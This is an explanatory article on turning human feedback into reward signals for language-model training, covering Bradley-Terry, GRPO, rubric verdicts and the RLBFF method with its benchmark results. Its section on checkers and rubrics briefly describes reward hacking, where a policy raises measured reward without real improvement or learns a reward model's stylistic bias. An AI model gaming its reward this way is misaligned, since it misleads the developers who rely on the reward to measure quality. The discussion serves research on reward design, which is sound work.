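# Turning Human Feedback into Rubric Verdicts for Reward Models

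## Reward models, verdicts and the points where judgment is made coarser

Language models first learn by predicting text, and most later learn from judgments of their answers. Text prediction teaches a model to imitate what people write, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. For the later stage, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model then scores the far larger number of answers that the original model, called the policy, writes during training.

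People judge responses in loose, mixed terms, such as "clear but wrong in one place", "too long" or "better than the other one". Training requires numbers, so developers replace a richer judgment with one that has fewer possible values. This coarsening can happen at several points between the annotator and the policy.

### How judgments become scores

The most common judgment in RLHF is a comparison, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives practical reasons for preferring comparisons to ratings. The weaker response gives the annotator a baseline, and a ranking of N responses yields N(N−1)/2 pairs, so ranking eight responses produces 28 training examples, while rating them produces eight.

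A comparison is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that every response has a hidden score r:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give each response a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.73, and a lead of three gives it 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one, so the pairs that the model ranks incorrectly affect training most.

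Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, give the example of a score of −14.5, which is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The size of the gap between two scores depends on how much annotators disagree. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the gap that fits best is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, although each annotator only chose "A" or "B".

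When annotators give ratings, developers can skip Bradley-Terry and train the reward model to predict the rating itself, with squared error as the loss. Either way, one number represents everything the annotators cared about. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if most of the preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, a model trained with Bradley-Terry may score detail and politeness higher everywhere, including on prompts where neither matters. The number also averages over people, and Chaudhari and colleagues point out that when annotators disagree, the result may not match any one person's preferences.

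### How scores train a policy

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually add a penalty, called the KL term, to keep the policy from drifting too far from the starting model. The annotators' comments and comparisons affect this stage only through the reward model's scores.

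What counts about the number depends on the algorithm. A widely used one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which a team at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt it samples a group of responses, scores them all, and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of that response and a negative one lowers it. Here is the arithmetic for groups of eight:

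| Rewards of the eight responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| three get 1, five get 0 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 for the three, −0.77 for the five |
| all eight get 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 for all |
| all eight get 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 for all |
| four get 0.71, four get 0.70 | 0.705 | 0.005 | +1 for four, −1 for the other four |

When all eight responses get the same reward, each reward equals the mean. The formula would then give 0/0, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so the result is zero. The policy learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt, whether it solved the problem eight times or failed eight times. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the KL term still produces a gradient, but this gradient carries no information about quality.

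These ties waste training time. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a policy on mathematics problems and found that the share of prompts with all responses correct kept growing as the policy improved, so each batch held fewer useful prompts. They then discarded every prompt whose responses were all right or all wrong, and kept sampling until the batch was full. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam, rose from 42 to 50 when they added this step. They added it last, on top of four other changes, so the gain may be different in another recipe.

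The group with rewards of 0.71 and 0.70 is the opposite of a tie between unequal responses, which gives the policy nothing to learn from. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the gap of 0.01, so the optimiser pushes exactly as hard as it would if four responses had scored 1 and four had scored 0. This is useful if the gap reflects a real difference in quality. But if the responses are equally good and the gap reflects the reward model's bias toward bullet points, the policy learns to write bullet points.

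### Checkers, judges and rubrics

Some tasks need no reward model. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the policy's answer with it. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *Tulu 3* (2024), which kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. The rule in *DAPO* is typical. A response earns 1 if its final answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise. *DAPO* also used a language model to rewrite problems so that the answers were whole numbers, which a program can parse easily. If the original answer was (a + √b)/c, for example, the new problem asked for a + b + c. When answers are written in freer form, checkers tend to reject correct ones because they fail to match equivalent expressions, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", an example from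 Wang and colleagues.

No program can check whether instructions are easy to follow, so developers often use a judge, which is a language model that reads a response and a criterion and returns a verdict. A criterion is one stated quality, such as "the steps are easy to follow". A verdict is the category that the judge or a person assigns, such as yes, no or partially met. If the possible verdicts are ordered, each level is called a grade. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights.

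In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require a rubric to state its criteria in plain language, make the relations between them explicit, divide quality into independent parts, and allow someone else to repeat the check. They also sort rubrics by granularity. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores each dimension separately, and an atomic rubric turns each criterion into a yes-or-no question. A rubric's score can go directly to the optimiser, without a trained reward model.

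Reward models, checkers and rubrics all measure a proxy for quality, and the optimiser works on that proxy. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the gap as Δ = r* − r̃, the true objective minus the measured reward. They trace hacking to compression, in which a reward with few dimensions gives the same value to very different behaviour, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score alike. They offer this as a hypothesis to organise a large literature. It is an argument against some coarse rewards, but the group with scores of 0.71 and 0.70 is also open to hacking, because there the reward makes a distinction it should not.

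### One comment in four forms

An invented example helps to see what coarsening removes. A user has asked for instructions on measuring out a liquid medicine, and an annotator writes about the response:

> The response is mostly helpful. The steps are easy to follow, but the dose conversion in step 3 is wrong and the last paragraph repeats the first.

Annotators for *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) wrote two to ten sentences on each response, starting with a fixed opening describing the response as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful.

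The comment keeps the most information when left as a paragraph, because it includes the annotator's reasons, the location of the error and an overall view. It still omits anything the annotator noticed but did not write down, and it does not show whether "mostly helpful" means that the annotator considered the wrong dose minor or did not weigh it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) acknowledges that language conveys much information per evaluation, but lists imprecise speech and cultural differences in usage among the obstacles to building a reward model from it.

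Converting the comment to a rating from 1 to 5 gives a 4, because "mostly" is the fourth of five levels, but it drops the comment's reasons. A response with correct doses and a dull style could also get a 4, and a reward model trained on the two ratings can't learn from them that one of these responses is dangerous.

A pairwise preference needs a second response. Suppose response B converts the dose correctly but jumbles its steps, and the annotator picks B. The record shows only that B beat A, not why, by how much, or whether either response was any good. If B had been a blank refusal, the annotator might well have picked A, and training would have raised A's score despite its wrong dose.

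Three yes-or-no verdicts might run as follows:

- The steps are easy to follow: yes.
- The dose conversion is correct: no.
- The response avoids repetition: no.

This form records the annotator's reasons but not how much each one mattered, so a wrong dose and a repeated paragraph each count as one "no". It also loses the annotator's overall judgment. The response meets one criterion in three, a score of 0.33, while the rating of 4 from the same comment becomes 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer can weight the dose criterion heavily, and probably should, but that weight would be the developer's judgment and not the annotator's.

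### Where the coarsening happens

The forms above differ in what information they drop. This loss can happen at four points in the process, and where it happens matters just as much.

Coarsening begins with the form that the annotator fills in. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators rate two responses from 1 to 5 and then state a preference between them on a graded scale with no option for a tie. Where the two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, a difference that the five-point ratings did not record. Some of that agreement must be chance, because three people choosing at random would all pick the same response a quarter of the time. The researchers then coarsened the preferences further by averaging the three closest and rounding to a whole number. If two annotators slightly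 preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other, the result was 0, a tie, even though annotators could not choose a tie themselves.

Annotators who write free text can give as much detail as they like, but some of it can be lost when their comments are converted into verdicts. *RLBFF* uses a language model to turn each comment into criteria with verdicts, and discards the verdict "partially" because it is unclear whether it means 10% or 90%. A different conversion of the same comments could avoid this loss.

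The judge grades new responses that no person has read, and the developer chooses which verdicts it can give on each criterion. If a criterion asks whether a dose conversion is correct, a judge limited to "yes" and "no" must give a small rounding error the same verdict as either a tenfold overdose or a perfect answer. With five grades, the judge can give the rounding error an intermediate grade, but it can also grade the same error less consistently across responses.

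The last point where judgment can be made coarser is the score passed to the optimiser. The developer can use the reward model's raw scores or first group them into a few levels. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, found that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good responses. When they grouped the scores into levels before training, the resulting policies were never significantly worse than those trained on raw scores, and were often much better.

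A finding about one of these points need not hold at another. *HelpSteer2-Preference* favours finer labels and *Discretizing Reward Models* favours coarser rewards, but the two results are compatible because a reward model and an optimiser use their inputs differently. A reward model pools thousands of labels, which can recover detail that each label lost. For example, 70 votes for A and 30 for B become a gap of 0.85 between their scores. GRPO compares a handful of responses to one prompt and acts on every difference in their rewards, real or not. A developer can therefore get a fine-grained reward from yes-or-no labels, or collect labels on a seven-point scale and pass the optimiser only a 0 or a 1.

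## From a written comment to yes-or-no criteria

Before a comment can become a set of verdicts, someone has to choose the criteria. Earlier projects used a list fixed in advance, which keeps the verdicts comparable but leaves out any remark that fits none of the categories. *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), by Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, instead takes the criteria from the comments themselves.

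### Fixed lists of categories

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark three kinds of error in the text of paragraph-length answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable facts; and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind. The first scored every part of a sentence, the second every sentence, and the third the whole response. The policy received a weighted score at the end of each unit, whereas ordinary RLHF gives it one number at the end of the response. In the medicine example, the policy would lose reward for the wrong dose conversion right after step 3 and earn some for the correct steps.

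Annotators often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. Agreement was lower when the same group of workers compared whole responses. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the more concrete definitions used for marking errors. Marking errors and comparing responses each took about six minutes per question. The policy trained on the three reward models did better on every kind of error than a policy trained on preferences.

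A second experiment tested how much the location of the reward matters. The researchers trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. In one run they applied the classifier once to the whole output, and in the other after each sentence. They then sampled four outputs per prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. These scores averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per output, and 0.081 after training with one per sentence. Both runs used the same classifier, so the difference comes from where in the text the researchers applied the reward.

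Fixed categories can also describe how users react to a response. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts users' unprompted judgments, such as "that's wrong" or "thank you", into five categories: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and expressing approval. A language model searched about 334,000 conversations and returned 173,859 examples. On a hand-labelled sample, 43% of the model's finds were correct, and it found 58% of the real cases. It never confused approval with criticism. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on the responses that users had approved of. A human annotator preferred the fine-tuned versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The originals had only been trained to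 predict text, so training on conversations of any kind may explain much of the gain.

Feedback such as "that's wrong" costs nothing to collect, but it rarely identifies the quality that the response lacked. Paid annotators who write a paragraph usually name that quality.

### How RLBFF extracts criteria

*RLBFF* starts from the *HelpSteer3* comments. There are 40,821 samples, each with a prompt, two responses and up to three comments on each response. A language model, DeepSeek V3, reads one comment at a time and lists the criteria the annotator applied. For each criterion, it quotes the supporting words from the comment and then answers "yes", "no" or "partially". The quotation comes first because, in early trials, the model often invented criteria when it did not have to cite anything.

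The extraction prompt contains the comment but not the user's request or the response, so the model cannot correct the annotator. If an annotator calls a correct dose wrong, the verdict repeats the mistake.

Four filters follow:

1. A string-matching program rejects criteria whose quotation does not plausibly come from the comment. This removes 2.2%.
2. The researchers drop "helpfulness", which is an overall judgment. It made up 4.5% of the extracted criteria, because every comment opens with a phrase about it.
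3. They drop every "partially" verdict, another 13.8%. Of the verdicts that remain, 64.6% are "yes" and 35.4% are "no".
4. They keep a criterion only if each of the other annotators of that response mentioned a similar one. An embedding model turns each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and two criteria match if the cosine similarity of their lists is above 0.8. Identical wording would score 1, and near-synonyms such as "accuracy" and "correctness" can pass.

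The agreement filter removes most of the criteria that are dropped. About 100,000 of the initial 1.2 million remain after it, or 33,000 if matching criteria are counted once. Each comment yields about five criteria at first, and the comments that keep any keep 1.27 on average, which implies that roughly two thirds of the comments contribute nothing to training. Wang and colleagues accept this loss because they had more criteria than they needed and did not want to train on one person's tastes.

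Agreement is a poor guide to importance, though. Anyone can see that a set of steps is easy to follow, but annotators will notice a wrong dose conversion only if they check the arithmetic. If only one of the three does so, the filter deletes the finding. The filter also favours broad criteria, because a specific remark seldom has a close match in two other comments. The 33,000 criteria use only 1,414 different phrasings. More than half of these are single words, and the most common ones concern clarity, accuracy and relevance. The filter compares the names of the criteria, and the researchers do not describe any check that the verdicts also agree.

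Here is how the invented comment might fare:

| Criterion | Quotation from the comment | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | "mostly helpful" | yes | dropped as an overall judgment |
| clarity | "The steps are easy to follow" | yes | kept if the other two annotators mention clarity |
| accuracy | "the dose conversion in step 3 is wrong" | no or partially | dropped if "partially"; if "no", kept only if the other two mention accuracy |
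| avoidance of repetition | "the last paragraph repeats the first" | no | kept if the other two mention repetition |

"Partially" would be a reasonable verdict on accuracy, since one step is wrong and the others are right. But *RLBFF* removes "partially" verdicts, so the comment's most serious remark would disappear. *RLBFF* lists this removal before the agreement filter, so if the other two annotators said outright that the dose was wrong, their verdicts would have no match from the first comment and would be removed too.

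The surviving record might contain only "clarity: yes". That is still less misleading than the rating of 4 out of 5, because a reward model trained on it learns something correct about clarity and nothing about the dose.

To check the extraction, three volunteers each read 126 comments, each paired with a criterion and verdict, and judged whether the pair was faithful to the comment. The majority accepted 88.9% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.447, usually described as moderate. Kappa can be moderate even when people usually agree, because they often agree by chance when most answers are "yes". If 85% of the individual answers were "yes", chance alone would produce agreement about 75% of the time, and a kappa of 0.447 would correspond to actual agreement of about 86%. A more important limitation is that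 the volunteers judged only the criteria the model had extracted, and did not look for remarks it had missed or serious remarks the filters had discarded.

### Three design choices

Wang and colleagues defend three choices: explicit criteria, labels on single responses, and binary verdicts.

They argue for explicit criteria because people approve of things for different reasons. The most popular comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct. A dataset that records only approval mixes these reasons. To test the idea, the researchers trained a second model on a single criterion, helpfulness. They labelled a response "yes" if all three annotators called it mostly or perfectly helpful, and "no" if all three called it slightly helpful or not helpful. This model scored 79.9 on RM-Bench and 71.4 on JudgeBench, two tests of reward models,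 while the model trained on many criteria scored 83.6 and 76.3.

Part of that lead comes from the choice of criterion at test time. With one fixed criterion for every test question, the second of these models led by 2.0 points on RM-Bench and trailed by 0.5 on JudgeBench. So training on many criteria probably helps, but by less than the headline scores suggest.

One argument for evaluating responses singly is that people usually write reviews this way. A restaurant review, for example, seldom names another restaurant for comparison. Another is that pairs invite position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Neither argument fits this dataset well, because the *HelpSteer3* annotators read both responses to a prompt in sequence and could review both before finalising their comments. This procedure was meant to calibrate the annotators and prevent harsh treatment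 of minor faults, so their comments on single responses already involve some comparison.

When responses are labeled one at a time, two bad ones can both get a "no", which a comparison cannot record. This is a better reason to label single responses than avoiding position bias. Position bias is a problem for language models that judge pairs. RewardAnything, an earlier model of this kind, picked the correct JudgeBench response 77.1% of the time when that response came first and 65.1% when it came second. But human annotators show little position bias. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected comparisons of the same responses on a scale from −3 to 3, and the average was −0.003. A Bradley-Terry reward model also avoids the problem because, although it learns from pairs, it scores one response at a time.

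The third argument concerns Likert ratings, where people pick a point on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. Early RLHF work at OpenAI and Anthropic found these scales hard to calibrate across annotators, because people disagree about what a 3 or a 4 should be. Wang and colleagues add that the problem is worse for a single criterion. A "very concise" response is hard to tell from a "concise" one, and annotators don't have to make that distinction if the only options are "concise" and "not concise".

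A yes-or-no criterion has fewer boundaries than a scale, but annotators can still disagree about where its one boundary lies. If a strict annotator calls a response concise only when it is under 100 words and a lenient one allows 200, they will give opposite verdicts on every response in between. On a five-point scale, the same responses might get a 3 from one and a 4 from the other. Binary verdicts therefore make disagreements rarer, but each one is a direct contradiction. Developers can also address uneven scales in other ways, such as learning from the data where each grade begins, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) does with ordinal feedback.

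People can use several grades consistently in good conditions. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* compared responses on a six-grade scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". Their agreement reached a weighted kappa of 0.890, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers had already removed outlying annotations and samples with large disagreements, which raises the figure, and grading a comparison may be easier than grading one quality of one response. Still, the result counts against the idea that graded judgments are too noisy to use.

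*RLBFF* does not settle whether binary values suit most criteria, because it reports no model trained with the third verdict, "partially", as a middle grade. The researchers take the low share of "partially" verdicts, 13.8%, as a sign that binary values do suit most criteria. But that share measures how often annotators hedged in writing, not how often quality was intermediate. An annotator who writes "the steps are clear" may mean anything from adequate to excellent.

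### From binary labels to a continuous score

The basic reward model in *RLBFF* starts from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. It reads a prompt, a response and a criterion, and learns to answer "Yes" or "No". Like any language model, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the reward compares two of them:

reward = log P(yes) − log P(no)

This quantity is the log-odds. It is 0 when "yes" and "no" are equally probable, 2.2 when the probability of "yes" is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.99. A Bradley-Terry score has no such fixed zero. In an example on the model's public page (NVIDIA, 2025), the answer "1+1=2" scores 4.875 for correctness and "1+1=3" scores −4.875, which correspond to "yes" probabilities of 0.992 and 0.008.

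The score measures how confident the model is that a response meets the criterion, although NVIDIA describes it as the extent to which the response does so. The two often correlate, since annotators tend to split on middling responses, but a minor error can score lower than a serious one. For example, an obvious rounding error produces a confident "no" on accuracy, while a tenfold overdose hidden in a long calculation may leave the model unsure and so result in a higher score. Dropping the "partially" verdicts probably doesn't help, because it removes borderline examples that could teach the model to recognize a middling response.

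The shape of the log-odds matters once the optimiser gets hold of it. Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt and all of them probably meet the criterion. GRPO turns the rewards into these advantages:

| P(yes) | Advantage if the reward is the log-odds | Advantage if the reward is P(yes) | Advantage if the reward is 1 for yes, 0 for no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −1.00 | −1.53 | 0 |
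| 0.95 | −0.58 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.98 | −0.05 | +0.61 | 0 |
| 0.999 | +1.63 | +1.12 | 0 |

With the verdicts as the reward, all four responses tie and the policy learns nothing. With the log-odds, which rise steeply near 1, the best response pulls the average above the other three and is the only one to get a positive advantage. When all the responses are bad, the few worst get a negative advantage and most of the others a positive one. Wang and colleagues see this as a useful adaptive mechanism, in which a successful policy concentrates on its best responses and a failing one moves away from its worst and explores. In their simulation of GRPO with 16 responses per group, responses with a P(yes) above 0.99 or below 0.01 had over three times the average influence on the update when the reward was the log-odds, and about 1.9 times when it was P(yes).

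This helps only if the difference between 0.98 and 0.999 is real. If both responses are equally accurate, the optimiser is acting on noise, a weakness Viswanathan and colleagues found in many popular reward models. *RLBFF* combines yes-or-no labels, the coarsest possible, with a very fine-grained reward. The evidence for the fine-grained reward comes from the simulation, since the researchers did not train a policy on rounded scores for comparison.

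### Results against Bradley-Terry

Both public benchmarks present pairs of responses and count how often a reward model scores the right one higher. *RM-Bench* (2024) covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. In its hard setting, the worse response is longer or has more formatting, so a model that rewards style will pick it. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) took difficult questions with known answers, sampled several responses from one strong model, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. The two responses in each of the 350 pairs have a similar style.

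For the baseline, Wang and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, trained on annotators' comparisons of the same responses.

| Test | RLBFF, criterion chosen for each subset | RLBFF, one fixed criterion | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 83.6 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 85.5 | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 80.5 | 79.6 | 64.2 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 76.3 | 70.9 | 68.9 |

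The hard setting gives the best evidence for the method. The Bradley-Terry model loses 25 points between easy and hard pairs, while the RLBFF model loses 5, and fixing the criterion barely changes this. Asking about accuracy seems to keep the model focused on accuracy. The tradeoff is a slightly lower score on easy pairs, where favoring length and formatting happens to pick the right response.

The two models learned from the same prompts and responses but from different human input, comments for RLBFF and comparisons for the baseline, so their scores do not isolate the effect of binary criteria. Other Bradley-Terry models trained on these comparisons also scored higher than the baseline. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a model trained only on the multilingual part reached 82.4 on RM-Bench, and one trained on the English parts reached 73.7 on JudgeBench. Against the stronger model on each test,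 RLBFF's lead shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.2 on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.6 on JudgeBench, although no single Bradley-Terry model achieved both scores. When the NVIDIA team repeated the original comparison with a much smaller base model (8 billion parameters), RLBFF led by 1.1 points on each benchmark.

The researchers also varied the agreement filter. A similarity threshold of 0.7 leaves 95,000 training examples, 0.8 leaves 33,000 and 0.9 leaves 11,000. The models trained on these sets scored 82.8, 83.6 and 81.9 on RM-Bench, and 72.3, 76.3 and 73.7 on JudgeBench. The researchers conclude that 0.8 is the best trade-off between quantity and quality. The evidence for that exact value is weak, because its 2.6-point lead over 0.9 on JudgeBench amounts to nine pairs. Two broader results are more informative: the stricter filter lowers the scores only slightly while leaving a third of the data,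 and the looser one brings no improvement with nearly three times as much.

Because RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly measure correctness, the researchers built a third test, PrincipleBench, for qualities such as clarity, relevance and avoidance of repetition. It has 487 pairs in which three annotators all agreed that one response met a criterion and the other did not. The RLBFF model scored 91.6, and the Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5 without ever seeing the criterion. It can only score that high if the response that meets the criterion is usually the better one overall, so PrincipleBench gives little evidence that a reward model follows the criterion it receives. A better test would use pairs in which one response is clearer and the other more accurate, and have the model judge each quality in turn.

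### Choosing the criterion at test time

An RLBFF reward model needs a criterion for every question, and the researchers supplied the criteria for the benchmarks. They say they chose the one that best describes each subset, and most of their choices fit that description. They used "correctness of answer" for mathematics and "accuracy" for the knowledge questions in JudgeBench. For the reasoning questions in JudgeBench, however, they used "ethical compliance". Those questions include logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and ethics has no obvious bearing on them. The most likely explanation is that someone tried several criteria on the benchmark and kept the one with the highest score, although the paper does not describe such a search.

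The safety questions raise a different problem because their criteria hint at the right answers. *RM-Bench* divides these questions into harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The researchers used "safety compliance" for the first group and "compliance with prompt instructions" for the second. Choosing between these criteria requires knowing whether a request is harmful, and a developer who already knew that would not need much help from a reward model.

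The fixed-criterion results in the table show how much these choices contribute. With "accuracy of information" as the criterion for every pair, the lead over the Bradley-Terry baseline falls from 5.1 points to 3.4 on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. Both models score 69.4 on the 98 reasoning pairs. The overall JudgeBench lead is seven pairs out of 350, too few to rule out luck.

The fixed criterion may be unfair to RLBFF in places. "Accuracy of information" is an odd criterion for a computer program, and an advantage of RLBFF is that users can choose a better one. A developer who scores only code can reasonably choose a criterion that suits code, but must base the choice on knowledge of the task or on separate validation data. If the developer uses the test questions to choose, the score will overstate performance on new questions.

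### Training a policy on the criteria

For policy training, Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model, built on Qwen3-32B, that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It scored 86.2 on RM-Bench and 81.4 on JudgeBench, but only 83.8 on PrincipleBench, below every model that answers without reasoning. The researchers suspect that reasoning models, which are trained largely on mathematics and code, give too much weight to correctness and too little to qualities such as clarity.

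The policy also started from Qwen3-32B and generated four responses to each prompt. The reward model judged them on the criterion attached to that training example, which came from a comment on an earlier response to the same prompt. The policy was not given the criterion, so it could not focus on a single quality such as clarity and, over many prompts, had to produce responses that would satisfy whichever criterion was used.

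A lost verdict does the most damage here. If "clarity" is the only criterion kept from the comments on the medicine prompt, the policy's new responses to that prompt can earn reward only for clarity. A clear response with the wrong dose would score as well as a clear response with the right one. The policy might still learn to be accurate from other prompts, but not from the prompt where an annotator caught the error.

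Training with the RLBFF reward model raised the policy's average scores on two benchmarks. Arena Hard v2 has 500 difficult prompts, mostly about code and mathematics, and a language model judges each response against one from OpenAI's o3-mini. The policy's score rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the RLBFF reward model and to 47.5 with the Bradley-Terry baseline. On WildBench, a broader set of 1,024 user requests, the score rose from 67.6 to 70.3 after training with RLBFF and stayed level after training with Bradley-Terry.

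These gains reflect two changes, because the RLBFF reward model also reasoned before each verdict, while the Bradley-Terry model did not. Reasoning takes over ten seconds per judgment, compared with less than a tenth of a second without it, but it also improves reward models trained on ordinary preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a reasoning model trained on all the comparisons scored 82.7 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench, up from 78.5 and 68.9 without reasoning. A policy trained with that model would have been a fairer baseline.

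In both papers, Llama 3.3 70B started with a WildBench score of 52.5. Its score rose to 59.2 after training with the non-reasoning RLBFF reward model, and to 60.0 with the Bradley-Terry model trained on the English comparisons. The training recipes differed, so the gap of 0.8 means little, but this rough comparison shows no advantage for binary criteria in the finished policy when neither reward model reasons.

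## Training on the comment without reducing it to verdicts

*RLBFF* discards most of what the HelpSteer3 annotators wrote, which matters only if a reward model or policy could have learned something from the missing text. Several teams have tested this by training on more of the text, although most of their methods still convert it into a few possible values before the optimiser uses it.

### Rewarding critiques that match a person's reasons

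A generative reward model reads a prompt and two responses, writes a critique of both, then names the better one. Developers usually train it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if it names the response that people preferred and 0 if it does not. In mathematics, bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer, but a guess between two responses is right half the time. When the guess is right, training reinforces whatever critique came before it.

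In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a team at Alibaba estimated how often this happens by comparing models' critiques with the HelpSteer3 annotators' comments on the same responses. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response, 26% of its critiques did not match the annotators' reasons. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a small generative reward model. Some of these critiques may have been sound and identified real faults that the annotators overlooked.

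The team's remedy is a bonus for critiques that resemble the human comment. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the main arguments from both texts and computes an F1 score. This combines precision, the share of the critique's arguments that are also in the comment, with recall, the share of the comment's arguments that are also in the critique:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

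The reward model then receives:

- −1 if the output has an invalid format
- 0 if it picks the wrong response
- 1 if it picks the right response and F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if it picks the right response and F1 is above 0.5, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1

The cutoff at 0.5 reduces the comparison of texts to a verdict of match or no match. Suppose an annotator rejects the medicine instructions because the dose is wrong and the last paragraph is repetitive, and GPT-5 mini counts both faults as main arguments. A critique that mentions only the dose has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, so it earns the bonus. A critique that mentions only the repetition earns the same bonus. A critique that identifies the wrong dose but adds two points the annotator didn't make has an F1 of 0.4 and earns no bonus.

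If every critique in a GRPO group picks the right response, only the bonus can separate them, and even this coarse one does. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the value of λ then doesn't affect the advantages, as long as it is above zero.

A small preliminary test suggests that human comments help language models judge critiques. The researchers labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and had language models do the same. GPT-5 mini agreed with 24 of the labels when it judged the critiques directly, and with 42 when it used their similarity to the human comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved less, from 36 to 45. The comments may help less as models improve.

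For the main comparison, the team trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the same 164,062 preference pairs, one with the bonus and one without. Accuracy across seven benchmarks averaged 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper reports 64.8% with the bonus, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The bonus raised accuracy on every benchmark, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The version with the bonus had a larger lead over RM-R1, which has the same base model and scored 57.6%, but that comparison is less informative because RM-R1 had different training data. The version without the bonus already beat RM-R1 by 4 points.

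The gain of 1.8 points is evidence that annotators' reasons are worth keeping, but not that they have to stay as text, because the researchers added a second yes-or-no verdict to the preference, on whether the critique gave the right reasons. They argue that methods like *RLBFF* work only where someone can specify the important criteria in advance, but they did not train a model on *RLBFF*'s verdicts for comparison. Both projects use HelpSteer3 comments, but with different base models and mostly different benchmarks, so we can't tell from their scores which use of the comments is better.

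Only 36,255 of the training pairs had human comments. In a smaller experiment, giving the bonus on those pairs alone was worse than giving no bonus. The team therefore trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for the remaining pairs, and kept updating it as the critiques changed. MetaRM learns from all-or-nothing rewards, split at 0.5, but predicts a continuous bonus. When the researchers rounded its predictions to all or nothing, average accuracy fell from 55.5% to 54.7%. This comparison directly tests the combination in *RLBFF* of coarse labels with a fine-grained reward, though the difference is small.

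*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the cut to use more of the comment. Its system lists the key points that a good critique should cover, and a verifier labels each one as matched, missing or incorrect, so this method too uses a rubric, with three possible verdicts for each criterion. The bonus is λ times 2m / (2m + u + 2e), where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique that covers one of two points scores 0.67 if it omits the other and 0.5 if it misstates it. With 12,000 commented pairs and 48,000 uncommented ones, the method beat both outcome-only training and the Alibaba method on seven benchmarks. It also uses the key points to help the reward model revise failed critiques, so the improvement is not due to the uncut score alone.

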